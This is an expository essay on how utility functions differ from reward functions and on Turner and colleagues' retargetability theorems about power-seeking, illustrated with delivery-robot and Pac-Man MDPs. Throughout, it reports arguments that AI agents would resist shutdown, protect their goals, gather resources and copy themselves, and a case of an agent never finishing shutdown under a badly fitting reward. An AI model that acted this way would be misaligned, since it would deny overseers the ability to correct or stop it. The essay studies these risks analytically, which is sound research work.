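# Utility functions, reward functions and retargetability in power-seeking arguments

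## Background: outcomes, rewards, policies and the question at issue

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and an agent with one chooses the action with the highest expected utility. A reward function assigns numbers to the situations an agent passes through or the actions it takes, and a planner or training process uses those numbers to produce behaviour. Both appear in arguments that most sufficiently capable AI agents would seek power, meaning that they would keep themselves running, gather resources and keep their options open, more or less regardless of their ultimate goals. The mathematical versions of these arguments hold an agent's decision procedure fixed, vary the utilities or rewards it is given, and count how often the agent seeks power.

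Suppose two delivery robots start each morning on the same landing. A dock, where a technician cuts a robot's power, is on the left, and a corridor on the right leads to a library at one end and a kitchen at the other. Each robot ends its day in one of these three places and receives a number from the designer's table: 10 for the library, 5 for the kitchen and 0 for the dock. Both go to the library. Then the designer swaps the 10 and the 5. The next morning one robot goes to the kitchen, and the other goes to the library again. The first robot's program finds the place with the highest number in the table and plans a route there. The second robot's program is a fixed list of moves, right and then left. It logs the number on arrival but never reads the log.

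Suppose someone proves that under most possible tables the highest number is somewhere other than the dock, and concludes that most robots would stay away from the dock. This is a sensible guess about how the robot that reads the table would behave under a table nobody has seen yet. But the proof is no evidence about the robot with the fixed list, which avoids the dock because its programmer wrote "right" and would roll into the dock every morning if she had written "left". An argument of this kind therefore also has to show that changing the numbers redirects what the agent brings about, a property called retargetability. How far a power-seeking argument applies to a given agent depends on whether the agent has this property, and with respect to which numbers.

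### The building as a Markov decision process

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from numerical rewards, the standard way to describe such a situation is as a Markov decision process (MDP). Sutton and Barto's widely used textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains MDPs in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Time runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent observes the state, meaning the current situation, and picks an action. One step later the environment returns a number, the reward, and a new state. An MDP consists of the possible states, actions and rewards, together with the probabilities p(s′, r | s, a) of arriving in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. An MDP is finite when it has finitely many states, actions and rewards.

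"Markov" means that these probabilities may depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state description, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. For example, if a robot with a low battery could not open the library door, the state "in the corridor" would leave out too much. The model would need separate states for a robot in the corridor with a charged battery and one with a low battery.

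We can model the robots' building with five states (landing, corridor, library, kitchen, dock) and two actions (left, right). From the landing, left leads to the dock and right leads to the corridor. From the corridor, left leads to the library and right leads to the kitchen. Every move succeeds with probability 1. The day ends when a robot reaches the library, kitchen or dock, so these are terminal states.

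The reward function is the rule that assigns the numbers. Here it gives 10 for arriving at the library, 5 for the kitchen and 0 for everything else, including the corridor. In Sutton and Barto's chess example, a natural reward function gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for draws and for every position before the end. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) starts with a "rewardless MDP", which has states, actions and transition probabilities but no rewards. Keeping the reward function separate in this way makes it possible to put many different reward functions into one environment and compare the results, just as the designer can change the table of rewards without changing the building.

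A policy specifies which action to take in each state. A robot in this building has two choices on the landing and two in the corridor, so it has four policies, ignoring terminal states, where there is nothing to decide. These policies lead to only three places, because the two that go left on the landing both end at the dock. Those two differ only in the action they assign to the corridor, which the robot never enters if it goes left.

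To compare policies one needs a total. The return is the sum of the rewards along a history, usually with later rewards counting for less. If R₁, R₂, R₃ are the rewards at successive steps and γ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1, the return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, going right and then left earns 0 on reaching the corridor and 10 on reaching the library, for a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The kitchen route has a return of 4.5 and the dock 0. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state, which here means going right and then left. Every reward function on a finite MDP has at least one optimal policy, and some have several.

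Discounting can change which policy is optimal. Suppose the dock paid 5, the library 10 and the kitchen 0. The dock is one step away and the library two, so the comparison is between 5 and 10γ, and the library wins only if γ is above 1/2. A robot with γ = 0.3 would take the 5. At γ = 0.9 the place with the highest number always wins in this building, however the designer distributes 10, 5 and 0, and the example keeps that value from here on. (Turner and colleagues let an agent remain in a terminal state and collect its reward at every later step. In this building that multiplies all three returns by the same factor and leaves the optimal policy where it was.)

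### Outcomes, lotteries and utility

An outcome is the final result of the agent's choice in the model. In the building, the outcome is one of the three end points. In other models, it is a whole history or an item that the agent obtains.

Choices do not always settle the outcome. Suppose the library door now sticks. A robot that heads for the library gets in with probability 0.4, and otherwise it drains its battery at the door and a porter carries it to the dock. Heading for the library now yields an outcome lottery, a probability distribution over outcomes: 0.4 on the library and 0.6 on the dock. The expected utility of a lottery weights the utility u of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

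EU(L) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

If the designer's numbers are the utilities, heading for the library has expected utility 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. Heading for the kitchen gives utility 5 with certainty, so an agent that maximises expected utility goes to the kitchen.

In that calculation the utilities came first and the choice followed. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in the 1940s, went the other way. They started from an agent's preferences among lotteries, with no numbers attached, and asked when those preferences could be described by numbers at all. Their theorem requires four conditions:

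- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes M at least as much as L, and N at least as much as M, likes N at least as much as L.
- Continuity: if M ranks between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: an agent that prefers L to M keeps that preference when someone mixes the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into both.

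If the preferences meet these conditions, there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The converse also holds. A utility function in this sense represents coherent preferences. It need not measure pleasure or money, and the theorem holds even if the agent never stores u or calculates with it.

The conditions are open to dispute. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump" argument. An agent that prefers the library to the kitchen, the kitchen to the dock and the dock to the library would pay a little for each swap and end up where it began, with less money. Completeness has weaker support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reports that many philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to have a view on every pair of options.

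The same entry explains how to recover the numbers from the preferences. We assign 10 to the best outcome, the library, and 0 to the worst, the dock. We then offer the agent a choice between the kitchen for certain and a lottery that gives the library with probability p and the dock otherwise, and raise p until the agent is indifferent. The kitchen's utility is 10 times that value of p, so it is 5 if p = 1/2 and 7.5 if p = 3/4.

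The end points 10 and 0 were arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each leaves all the preferences unchanged. Tripling the three values and adding 2, for example, gives 32, 17 and 2. The kitchen now scores 17 and the attempt on the library scores 0.4 × 32 + 0.6 × 2 = 14, so the kitchen still scores higher. An agent's preferences determine its von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities except for this scaling and shifting. For the same reason, a utility of 10 for one agent can't be compared with a utility of 10 for another.

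When there is risk, the spacing of the utilities matters as well as their order, so a change that preserves only the order can change which option has the highest expected utility. If the library has utility 8, the kitchen 4 and the dock 2, the ranking is the same as before, but trying for the library now has expected utility 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, which is higher than the kitchen's 4. (The arithmetic comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, where the choice is whether to carry an umbrella.)

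### Permuting the values

Scaling and shifting alter the numbers and leave the agent's preferences alone. A permutation keeps the same numbers and changes which outcome gets which. With three different values and three outcomes there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 arrangements, counting the original. With the library door repaired, they are:

| Library | Kitchen | Dock | Where the optimal policy ends |
|---|---|---|---|
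| 10 | 5 | 0 | Library |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Library |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Kitchen |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Kitchen |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Dock |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Dock |

The designer's swap at the start went from the first row to the third. A table's orbit is the full set of arrangements it generates. Repeated values make the orbit smaller. For example, 10, 0 and 0 have only three distinct arrangements, one for each place the 10 can go. The last column is the same whether the numbers are rewards on arrival or utilities of the three outcomes.

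In four of the six rows, the optimal first move is to the right, away from the dock, even though no row contains a bonus for staying switched on. Two of the three places are down the corridor, so the 10 is there in two thirds of the arrangements.

### Instrumental convergence

The informal claim predates these counting arguments. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These included drives to improve themselves, protect their utility functions from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. His stock example is a chess robot. Survival is not part of its goal, but it can't play chess when switched off, so any action that lets someone switch it off scores very low on its utility function. Omohundro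 (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, added that the robot would try to copy itself onto other machines, and that space, time, matter and free energy are useful for almost any goal. The self-protection argument is short, and Omohundro (2016) reports in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew explains it to his friends.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent pursues an instrumental goal as a means to something else, and a final goal for its own sake. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's cognition, developing better technology and acquiring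 resources. Even an agent with a modest final goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could go on gathering resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, provided that checking did not require it to give up anything it cared about.

Bostrom also hedged the thesis. An agent might change its own final goals to make a promise credible, or drop part of a utility function that takes too much space to store. An agent with capable rivals may not find expansion worthwhile. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, whereas most people file their tax returns for good instrumental reasons without having a drive to do so. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove every inconsistency that an adversary could exploit. Bostrom replied that an agent with incoherent beliefs loses little by keeping them if it never expects to meet a clever bookmaker.

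The thesis does not say how wide a "wide range of final goals" is, or how to weigh one goal against another. Critics, including the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, have suggested that the whole worry comes from picturing machines as people. In response, Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. They say that optimal policies "tend to" take an action when it is optimal for most reward functions. The building is a toy version of this result, in which the majority is four rows out of six. But they used optimal policies to stand in for highly intelligent agents, and an optimal policy by definition fits whatever reward function is in force. The second robot's policy does not, because the robot follows the same fixed route under all six tables and that route is optimal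 under only two. Turner and colleagues left the step to learned, real-world policies for later work.

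## How a reward function differs from a utility function

The two delivery robots received the same table of numbers, but only one chose according to it. This could not happen with a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, which describes the agent's own preferences. How a reward function relates to an agent's choices depends on how the software that receives it uses the numbers. There are three main possibilities.

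| Use of the rewards | What goes in | What comes out | The agent's utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | A model of the environment and a reward function | The policy with the highest expected return | The return, as a function of histories |
| Training | An adjustable policy, its experience and the rewards for that experience | An adjusted policy | Whatever goal describes the trained policy's choices, if any goal does |
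| Observation | The reward signal, as something the agent perceives | Actions | May include the signal, if the agent cares about it |

### Rewards given to a planner

The robot that reads the table is a planner, which takes the route with the highest return. An expected-utility maximiser would do the same if its outcomes were whole histories and each history's utility were its return. The planner's utility function therefore follows from the reward function, but the two differ because a reward is assigned to a single step and a utility to a whole history.

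Adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change an agent's preferences, but adding the same constant to every reward can. Suppose the designer subtracts 20 from every reward in the building, so that the reward is −20 at the dock and in the corridor, −15 in the kitchen and −10 in the library. Going to the library now has a return of −20 + 0.9 × (−10) = −29, and going to the dock has a return of −20. The planner goes to the dock because the day ends there one step sooner.

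The designer can also change the rewards drastically without changing any choice. Suppose she goes back to the original table, adds a reward of 9 for entering the corridor and subtracts 10 from whatever reward the robot receives on leaving it. The reward is now 0 for the library and −5 for the kitchen. The library route returns 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9, the kitchen route returns 9 + 0.9 × (−5) = 4.5 and the dock returns 0, all as before. Someone who read the new table as a list of how good each place is would wrongly conclude that the designer valued the corridor most and didn't care whether the robot reached the library or the dock. Ng, Harada and Russell published the general method in 1999. Designers "shape" rewards in this way to give a learning system useful feedback sooner.

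Going in the other direction, from a utility function over histories to a table of rewards, is not always possible. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as the maximisation of expected cumulative reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what preferences must be like for this to be true. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions are enough if the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it. One simply pays the agent, at each step, the amount by which that step raised the utility of the history so far. If the reward may depend only on the latest step, the preferences must meet a fifth condition: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends on t alone. Preferences meet all five conditions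 exactly when a utility function for them has the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Some ordinary goals fail this test. Suppose the owner wants the robot to alternate, so that over two days she prefers one visit to the library and one to the kitchen, in either order, to two visits to the same place. If each place has a fixed reward, the kitchen's must be higher for the robot to prefer library–kitchen to library–library, but the library's must be higher for it to prefer kitchen–library to kitchen–kitchen. No reward table can meet both conditions. The designer can solve this by adding yesterday's destination to the state, so that "library after kitchen" has its own entry.

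*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that a plain sum of rewards is enough only for preferences that meet an additivity axiom. Other preferences need a second signal that multiplies rewards. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cautions those who accept the reward hypothesis that a reward function can't encode a goal on which some outcomes are incomparable, because such a goal violates completeness.

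Even experts confuse the reward for a step with the utility of a history. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing reward functions and found that they typically weighed how good each state–action pair was relative to the others. Reinforcement learning algorithms maximize cumulative reward, so the experts specified the wrong task.

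### Rewards used to train a policy

Now take a third robot, which learns by trial and error. To keep the arithmetic short, it starts each trip in the corridor and has one choice, library or kitchen. Its policy consists of two adjustable numbers, a for the library and b for the kitchen, and the probability that it goes to the library is

P(library) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where exp(a) means e to the power a. Both numbers start at 0, so each place has probability 0.5.

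After each trip, a training program updates the two numbers with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method. Policy-gradient methods use experience to estimate which direction of change in a policy's parameters would raise expected reward, then adjust the parameters in that direction. The program raises the number for the chosen place by α × R × (1 − p) and lowers the other by the same amount, where R is the reward, p is the robot's probability of choosing the place it chose, and α is the learning rate, which we set to 0.1.

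On its first trip the robot happens to go to the kitchen and the table pays 5. The program raises b by 0.1 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and lowers a to −0.25. The probability of going to the kitchen is now

exp(0.25) / (exp(0.25) + exp(−0.25)) ≈ 0.62

The calculation used the 5 only as a multiplier on the size of the change. A reward of 10 would have raised the probability to 0.73, a reward of 0 would have left it at 0.5, and a reward of −5 would have cut it to 0.38. Neither the robot nor the program compared the kitchen's 5 with the library's 10, and the robot became more likely to go to the kitchen, which ranks second in the table. If it also goes there on the next two trips, the probability rises to 0.76. The chance of three kitchen trips in a row is about 22%.

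On average, the updates favour the library. If the robot starts out equally likely to choose either room, a trip to the library moves the gap between a and b by 1.0 in the library's favour and a trip to the kitchen moves it by 0.5 the other way, so the expected change is 0.25 towards the library. In this sense the training process pushes towards high reward, and the table ranks outcomes for that process. But the robot need not contain that ranking. After a thousand trips its policy still consists of two numbers, and neither stands for the 10 or the 5. If the designer stops training once the robot reliably goes to the library and then swaps the values in the table, the robot keeps going to the library.

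We could say this robot prefers the library, but that adds little to our understanding of a policy with two parameters. A large neural network trained by the same rule might plan and pursue a goal across many situations. A utility function might then describe its choices well. That function would be its learned goal, which can differ from the reward function the designer used in training.

### Rewards the agent observes

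In the usual training setup, the policy takes in observations and outputs actions but never receives the reward, which the training program uses afterwards to adjust the policy. But a designer can show the agent the reward, and sometimes the agent can infer it from its observations. Bowling and colleagues treat these cases separately from those in which an outside observer supplies the reward.

Suppose a display in each room shows the reward for arriving there. One robot wants to be in the library, and another wants to see a high number. While the displays work, both go to the library. Then a fault makes the kitchen display show 20, which is higher than the library's number, and both robots learn of it. The robot that wants a high number now goes to the kitchen, while the other still goes to the library. Only the robot that wants a high number has a utility function that depends on the reward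 signal.

Some theoretical agents are defined as pursuing reward. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, receives rewards along with its observations and chooses actions to maximise the total expected reward. This doesn't establish whether ordinary training also produces agents that care about the reward signal.

### Drexler, Mikulik and Turner

Several writers have objected to treating reward as utility, for different reasons. Drexler (2019), in the Future of Humanity Institute report *Reframing Superintelligence*, complained that safety discussions pictured a reinforcement learning system as an agent seeking reward. He distinguished between the developers, the training system and the agents it produces. The training system runs agents, records the results and uses rewards as information to compute improved versions. In his words, rewards "are not sources of value for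 agents". The product need not be an agent, since researchers have also used reinforcement learning to design neural network architectures.

Drexler's best evidence comes from DeepMind's work on agents that play many Atari games. Each game has its own scoring system, and researchers found that they could not scale and add the scores as if they measured a single quantity. They had to keep adjusting the scores to get useful learning signals across different games and stages of training. Nobody would rescale a utility function to speed up an agent's learning. Drexler also pointed out that modern systems pool the experience of many copies of an agent running in parallel. One copy's rewards change the policy of all the copies. A copy may also take actions that lower its own reward because they help the others learn, so it is hard to see whose utility the rewards could be.

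He did not conclude that reinforcement learning is safe. A system with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts could do enormous damage, for example by crashing a power grid to profit from a short position.

Mikulik's essay *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) distinguishes systems that have been optimised from systems that optimise. Engineers have optimised the bottle cap for keeping bottles shut, but the cap isn't trying to achieve anything. Evolution optimised humans for replication, yet most people pursue other things. If people cared about replication as such, many more of them would donate sperm or eggs. Similarly, training optimises a policy for reward, but that doesn't settle whether the policy pursues a goal, or which one. Mikulik used "utility" loosely, for whatever a system is pursuing, and did not claim that trained agents maximise expected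 utility. Other writers had already used the contrast between utility and reward differently, to distinguish agents with a goal of their own from agents that try to maximise an external reward signal.

Turner, who was first author on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, went further than Mikulik. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that a reward function is the wrong type of object to be a goal. A utility function expresses how good outcomes are relative to each other, whereas reward, on his account, changes the agent by strengthening the computations that led to it. If someone presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a bin, each press strengthens whatever routines were active at the time, such as one for grabbing trash that appears in the centre of the robot's view. Turner proposed replacing the word "reward", which suggests pleasure, with "cognition-updater".

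The kitchen update above is a small example of what Turner describes. In a note added in 2023, he said that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, the family that includes REINFORCE. He had also written that, for the claim about types, the choice of algorithm should not matter as long as it uses reward to compute local updates. That seems too broad, because some algorithms keep a table of estimated returns and pick the action with the highest estimate. Such an agent ranks its actions by numbers derived from the rewards, so it is much closer to the planner than to the robot with two adjustable parameters. Turner discusses one such method, value iteration, and replies that the theorems guaranteeing an optimal policy have conditions that fail in the real world, where a machine that tried every action once would soon destroy itself. This is a good reason to doubt that the estimates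 will be accurate, but the agent would still use them to choose its actions.

Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for reward. If a robot gets reward only at the exit of a maze, and the exit is the only red object there, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the exit and for reaching red things. Turner is answering a natural objection, that we should expect policies that aim at reward because training searches for policies that get a lot of it. But this gives no reason to expect any one of the three goals over the others.

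This answer leaves a disagreement about words. A person can accept everything Turner says about updates and still call reward the objective of the training process, as Mikulik does. The two would predict the same change in probabilities after the trip to the kitchen, but they would have researchers do different things. Mikulik wants to know how the learned goal compares with the reward function, and one approach he considers is to find a good reward function and then make the learned goal match it. Turner would stop looking for reward functions that are safe to maximise and ask which computations a given schedule of rewards would build up.

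### Rewards as a statement of what the designer wants

Many designers reasonably write reward functions to express how good things are. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes learning from a user's feedback a reward function that captures the user's intentions (the "What?"), then training a policy to optimise it (the "How?"). Used this way, the reward function is a model of the user's utility function, and it can be a good model even if its outputs affect the agent only as multipliers in an update rule.

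In practice, reward functions usually mix the designer's preferences with features that help the algorithm learn. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on research teams that had published work on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. All eight teams that described their design process when asked had written down a weighted sum, then adjusted it by trial and error until the algorithm learned a policy they were happy with. Some of this adjustment probably corrected a poor first description of what the team wanted. But Booth and colleagues found that trial and error also overfits a reward function to the learning algorithm in use, whereas a statement of someone's preferences would not depend on the algorithm.

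Designers also tend to reward progress. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 10 of 11 participants who tuned rewards for a simulated lunar lander chose dense rewards, which give the learner feedback along the way, over sparse ones, which give feedback mostly at the end.

### Rewards that mix ends with means

Rewarding progress can go badly wrong, even with an agent that maximises exactly the reward it gets. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with an example in which an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant cannot tell from this choice alone why she made it. It should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she is only thinking of her health.

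Their main example is an MDP with three states, which we can restate using a delivery robot. Waiting for a parcel has a true reward of 0, carrying one has a true reward of −1 because it is a nuisance, and delivering one has a large true reward M. A waiting robot that tries to get a parcel succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. Once it has a parcel, it can deliver it at the next step or hold on to it, and after a delivery it goes back to waiting. The robot maximises its long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted return.

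Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. A robot that always moves on spends, on average, 100 of every 102 steps waiting, one carrying and one delivering. Its average reward is (−1 + 100)/102 ≈ 0.97, which is the highest possible average. The lowest is −1, which a robot gets if it picks up a parcel and holds it forever.

Suppose the designer regards carrying a parcel as progress and sets a reward of 5 for it, a twentieth of the reward for a delivery. Under the new rewards, the robot that delivers averages (5 + 100)/102 ≈ 1.03 per step and the robot that holds on to its parcel averages 5. A robot that maximises the new average therefore never delivers anything, and it scores −1 under the true rewards, the lowest possible score. With the other values unchanged, any reward above 0.99 for carrying has the same effect.

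The general result concerns reward functions that mix true reward with value. The value of a state here measures how good the future is from that state on, relative to the long-run average, if the agent acts optimally. In the example, carrying is worth about 97 more than waiting and delivering about 99 more, although the true reward for carrying is negative. Marklund and colleagues say that a reward function conflates the two to degree β if, apart from scaling and shifting, it equals

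(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

They prove that for any fixed minimum β above zero, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy optimal for the mixed reward earns a true average of −1. With M at 100 and ε at 0.01, the robot already stops delivering when β is a little over 0.02.

Standard methods for learning rewards from human choices can produce such a function without a designer writing it by hand. These methods show people pairs of short clips of behaviour and assume that people prefer the clip with more reward. But people also look at where a clip ends, and may pick the one that leaves the robot holding a parcel. Marklund and colleagues model a person who judges each clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state. If all the clips are single steps, and there are enough comparisons to connect every state, the learned reward function is the value function plus a constant.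 In their example, this leads to the worst possible behaviour whenever M is above a threshold, which is only about 1.01 when ε is 0.01.

Something similar happened in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to get past a ladder to reach a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on the game with a reward function learned from human feedback, and the agent stayed at the top rung of the ladder indefinitely. There was no limit on how long it could stay there, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game and the supply of reward. The proofs cover only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in environments where the agent can't often revisit high-reward states but can linger in promising but unrewarding ones. They concede that their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real reward functions.

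Rewarding a means is not always a mistake. The 9 points for entering the corridor did no harm because the designer took them back when the robot left. The parcel bonus was harmful because the robot could collect it again at every step and keep the points.

Marklund and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a case where a person wants an agent to shut itself down. Steps towards shutdown have high value for that person, so a learned reward function may give a small reward for each one. An agent that maximises this reward has a reason to keep taking such steps without ever completing the shutdown. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, which stays on so that it can play chess, this agent stays on because its reward function poorly represents one particular goal, switching itself off.

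## Retargetability: the definition and the counting theorem

In Marklund and colleagues' example, an agent never finishes shutting down because of one badly fitting reward function. Turner and colleagues had asked more generally how many reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown in a given environment. Since there are infinitely many reward functions, they took one at a time and counted how many of its permutations make avoiding shutdown optimal.

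### Why most permutations favour keeping options open

Suppose a table makes the dock the best place for the delivery robot to go. If we swap the dock's number with the library's, the library becomes the best place, and the robot should turn right. The same swap works on every table that makes the dock best, and it never turns two tables into the same one. Each of these tables therefore has its own partner that makes the library best, so there are at least as many tables for which the robot should turn right as tables for which it should go to the dock.

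The swap works because the right-hand side of the building contains what Turner and colleagues call a copy of the left-hand side. If we exchange the names "dock" and "library", the one option on the left becomes one of the options on the right. Having more options on the right would not be enough. Suppose the robot can now reach the library and kitchen only by two unreliable lifts. One goes to either room with equal probability, and the other goes to the library with probability 0.4 and the kitchen with probability 0.6. The designer's numbers are 10, 9 and 0. The dock is the best option if it has the 10. It is also the best if it has the 9, because a lift is then worth at most 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot should turn right only when the dock has the 0, so the dock is best in four of the six arrangements, even though there are two options on the right and one on the left. Renaming the rooms cannot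 turn a certain arrival at the dock into a gamble, so neither lift is a copy of the dock option.

Timing can also break the match. A robot with a discount rate of 0.3 chooses a 5 at the dock over a 10 in the library. If we remove the lifts and restore the table's original numbers, the robot chooses the dock whenever the dock has the 10 or the 5, which is again four of the six arrangements.

Turner and colleagues proved some results that hold at every discount rate but need a copy that matches the original step by step. Their other results concern agents that maximise long-run average reward. Only the final destination matters to these agents, so suitable copies are much easier to find. If such an agent could remain forever in a given state, and could also remain forever in at least one other, then for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations make it optimal to end up elsewhere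 as make it optimal to end up in the given state. This applies both to standing idle in the middle of a room and to being switched off. But a robot that is switched off can't go on to another state, as it could from the middle of a room, so a policy that ends up elsewhere has to avoid shutdown altogether.

### From optimality to retargetability

The swap argument works even if the robot chooses badly. A faulty robot that always goes to the place with the lowest number also avoids the dock in four arrangements out of six, because the lowest number is at the dock in only two. The argument requires only that swapping the numbers redirects the robot. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) assumes this instead of optimality, and its theorem covers many decision rules that are far from optimal.

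Turner took the word "retargetability" from Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*. Flint wrote about physical systems that keep moving towards a small set of target configurations even if something disturbs them. He called such a system retargetable if a microscopic change would give it a different target. For example, if a robot is carrying a vase to a certain spot, changing a few registers in its memory can make it take the vase somewhere else. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley has no such registers. A tree is an intermediate case, because changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the genetic code in all of its cells at once.

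Turner dropped the requirement that the change be physically small, and instead required it to be a change in a parameter of the procedure that selects the agent's behaviour. His formal definition is also more specific than Flint's, because it applies to a decision rule, a set of allowed parameters and two sets of outcomes. The same robot can therefore be retargetable from one set of outcomes to another but not between a different pair.

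### The definitions

Turner and Tadepalli's running example is the arcade game *Pac-Man*. In their simplified version, going left leads to being killed by a ghost, and going right leads to either a cherry or an apple. A is the set containing only death, and B is the set containing the cherry and the apple. The three outcomes get the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order from a utility function instead of the game's score, and the agent brings about the outcome with the highest value.

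We write p(X | θ) for the probability that an agent brings about an outcome in the set X when its targeting parameter is θ. In Pac-Man, θ is the utility function. A parameter θ favours B if p(B | θ) is greater than p(A | θ), and favours A if p(B | θ) is less than p(A | θ). Θ is the set of allowed parameters.

If φ is a permutation, φ·θ is the parameter we get by rearranging θ according to φ. The orbit of θ is the set of its arrangements, as before, but limited to those that belong to Θ. "For most parameters, B over A" then means that, in the orbit of every θ in Θ,

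(number of parameters that favour B) ≥ n × (number of parameters that favour A)

where n is at least 1. A larger n makes the claim stronger, and Turner and colleagues' earlier results used n = 1. They compared the orbit to an electorate in which each permutation casts one vote. Ties count for neither side. The inequality has to hold in each orbit separately, so nobody has to decide how likely one orbit is compared with another. Within an orbit, though, every arrangement gets an equal vote, an assumption that critics have questioned.

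A decision rule is simply retargetable from A to B if there is one permutation φ that turns every parameter favouring A into a parameter favouring B. This definition assumes that Θ contains all the permutations of its members. The n-fold version drops the assumption and uses several permutations. For each orbit, we must be able to choose permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions:

- Redirection: if θ favours A, each of φ₁·θ, …, φₙ·θ favours B.
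- Admissibility: each of these new parameters belongs to Θ.
- Distinctness: two different permutations in the list never lead to the same new parameter, even if they start from different parameters that favour A.

In Pac-Man, we can use two permutations. One swaps the values of death and the apple, and the other swaps the values of death and the cherry. The agent dies under two utility functions, u and u′ in the table.

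| Death | Apple | Cherry | Where it comes from | What the agent brings about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | u | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | u, with death and apple swapped | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | u, with death and cherry swapped | Cherry |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | u′ | Death |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | u′, with death and apple swapped | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | u′, with death and cherry swapped | Cherry |

Both swaps always move the 10 from death to a fruit, so redirection holds. All six arrangements are allowed, and the swaps produce four different ones. The rule is therefore twofold retargetable from death to fruit, and the agent stays alive under four of the six utility functions.

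### The proof

Turner and Tadepalli's main theorem is that if a decision rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B, then every orbit contains at least n times as many parameters that favour B as favour A. The proof works separately on each orbit.

1. Suppose that a parameters in the orbit favour A. Apply φ₁ to each of them. A permutation can always be undone, so different parameters stay different, and the result is a new parameters.
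2. By redirection, all of these favour B. By admissibility, they all belong to Θ, so they are in the orbit.
3. Do the same with φ₂, φ₃ and so on up to φₙ. This gives n groups, each containing a parameters that favour B.
4. By distinctness, no parameter belongs to two of the groups. Together they contain n × a different parameters, so at least that many parameters in the orbit favour B.

In the Pac-Man example, a = 2 and n = 2, so at least four parameters favour B. Here the two groups contain every parameter that favours B, so there are exactly four.

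It follows that B is at least as likely as A under at least n/(n + 1) of the parameters in every orbit. Let a be the number of parameters in an orbit that favour A, b the number that favour B, and t the number of ties. The share under which B is at least as likely as A is then (b + t)/(a + b + t). Ties can only raise this share, and b is at least n × a, so the lowest possible share is na/(a + na) = n/(n + 1). For Pac-Man this is two thirds. Turner and colleagues had conjectured that if going right led to 500 times as many options as going left, right would be better under at least 500 times as many reward functions as left. The share would then be at least 500/501, or about 99.8%. Turner and Tadepalli proved the conjecture for options that contain enough copies.

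The bound does not guarantee that B is ever strictly more likely. Suppose a robot on the landing tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go left or right. No table makes the dock more likely than the other rooms, so there is nothing to redirect, and the rule is retargetable from the dock to the other rooms for every n. The weak inequality holds under every table, but only because the two probabilities are equal.

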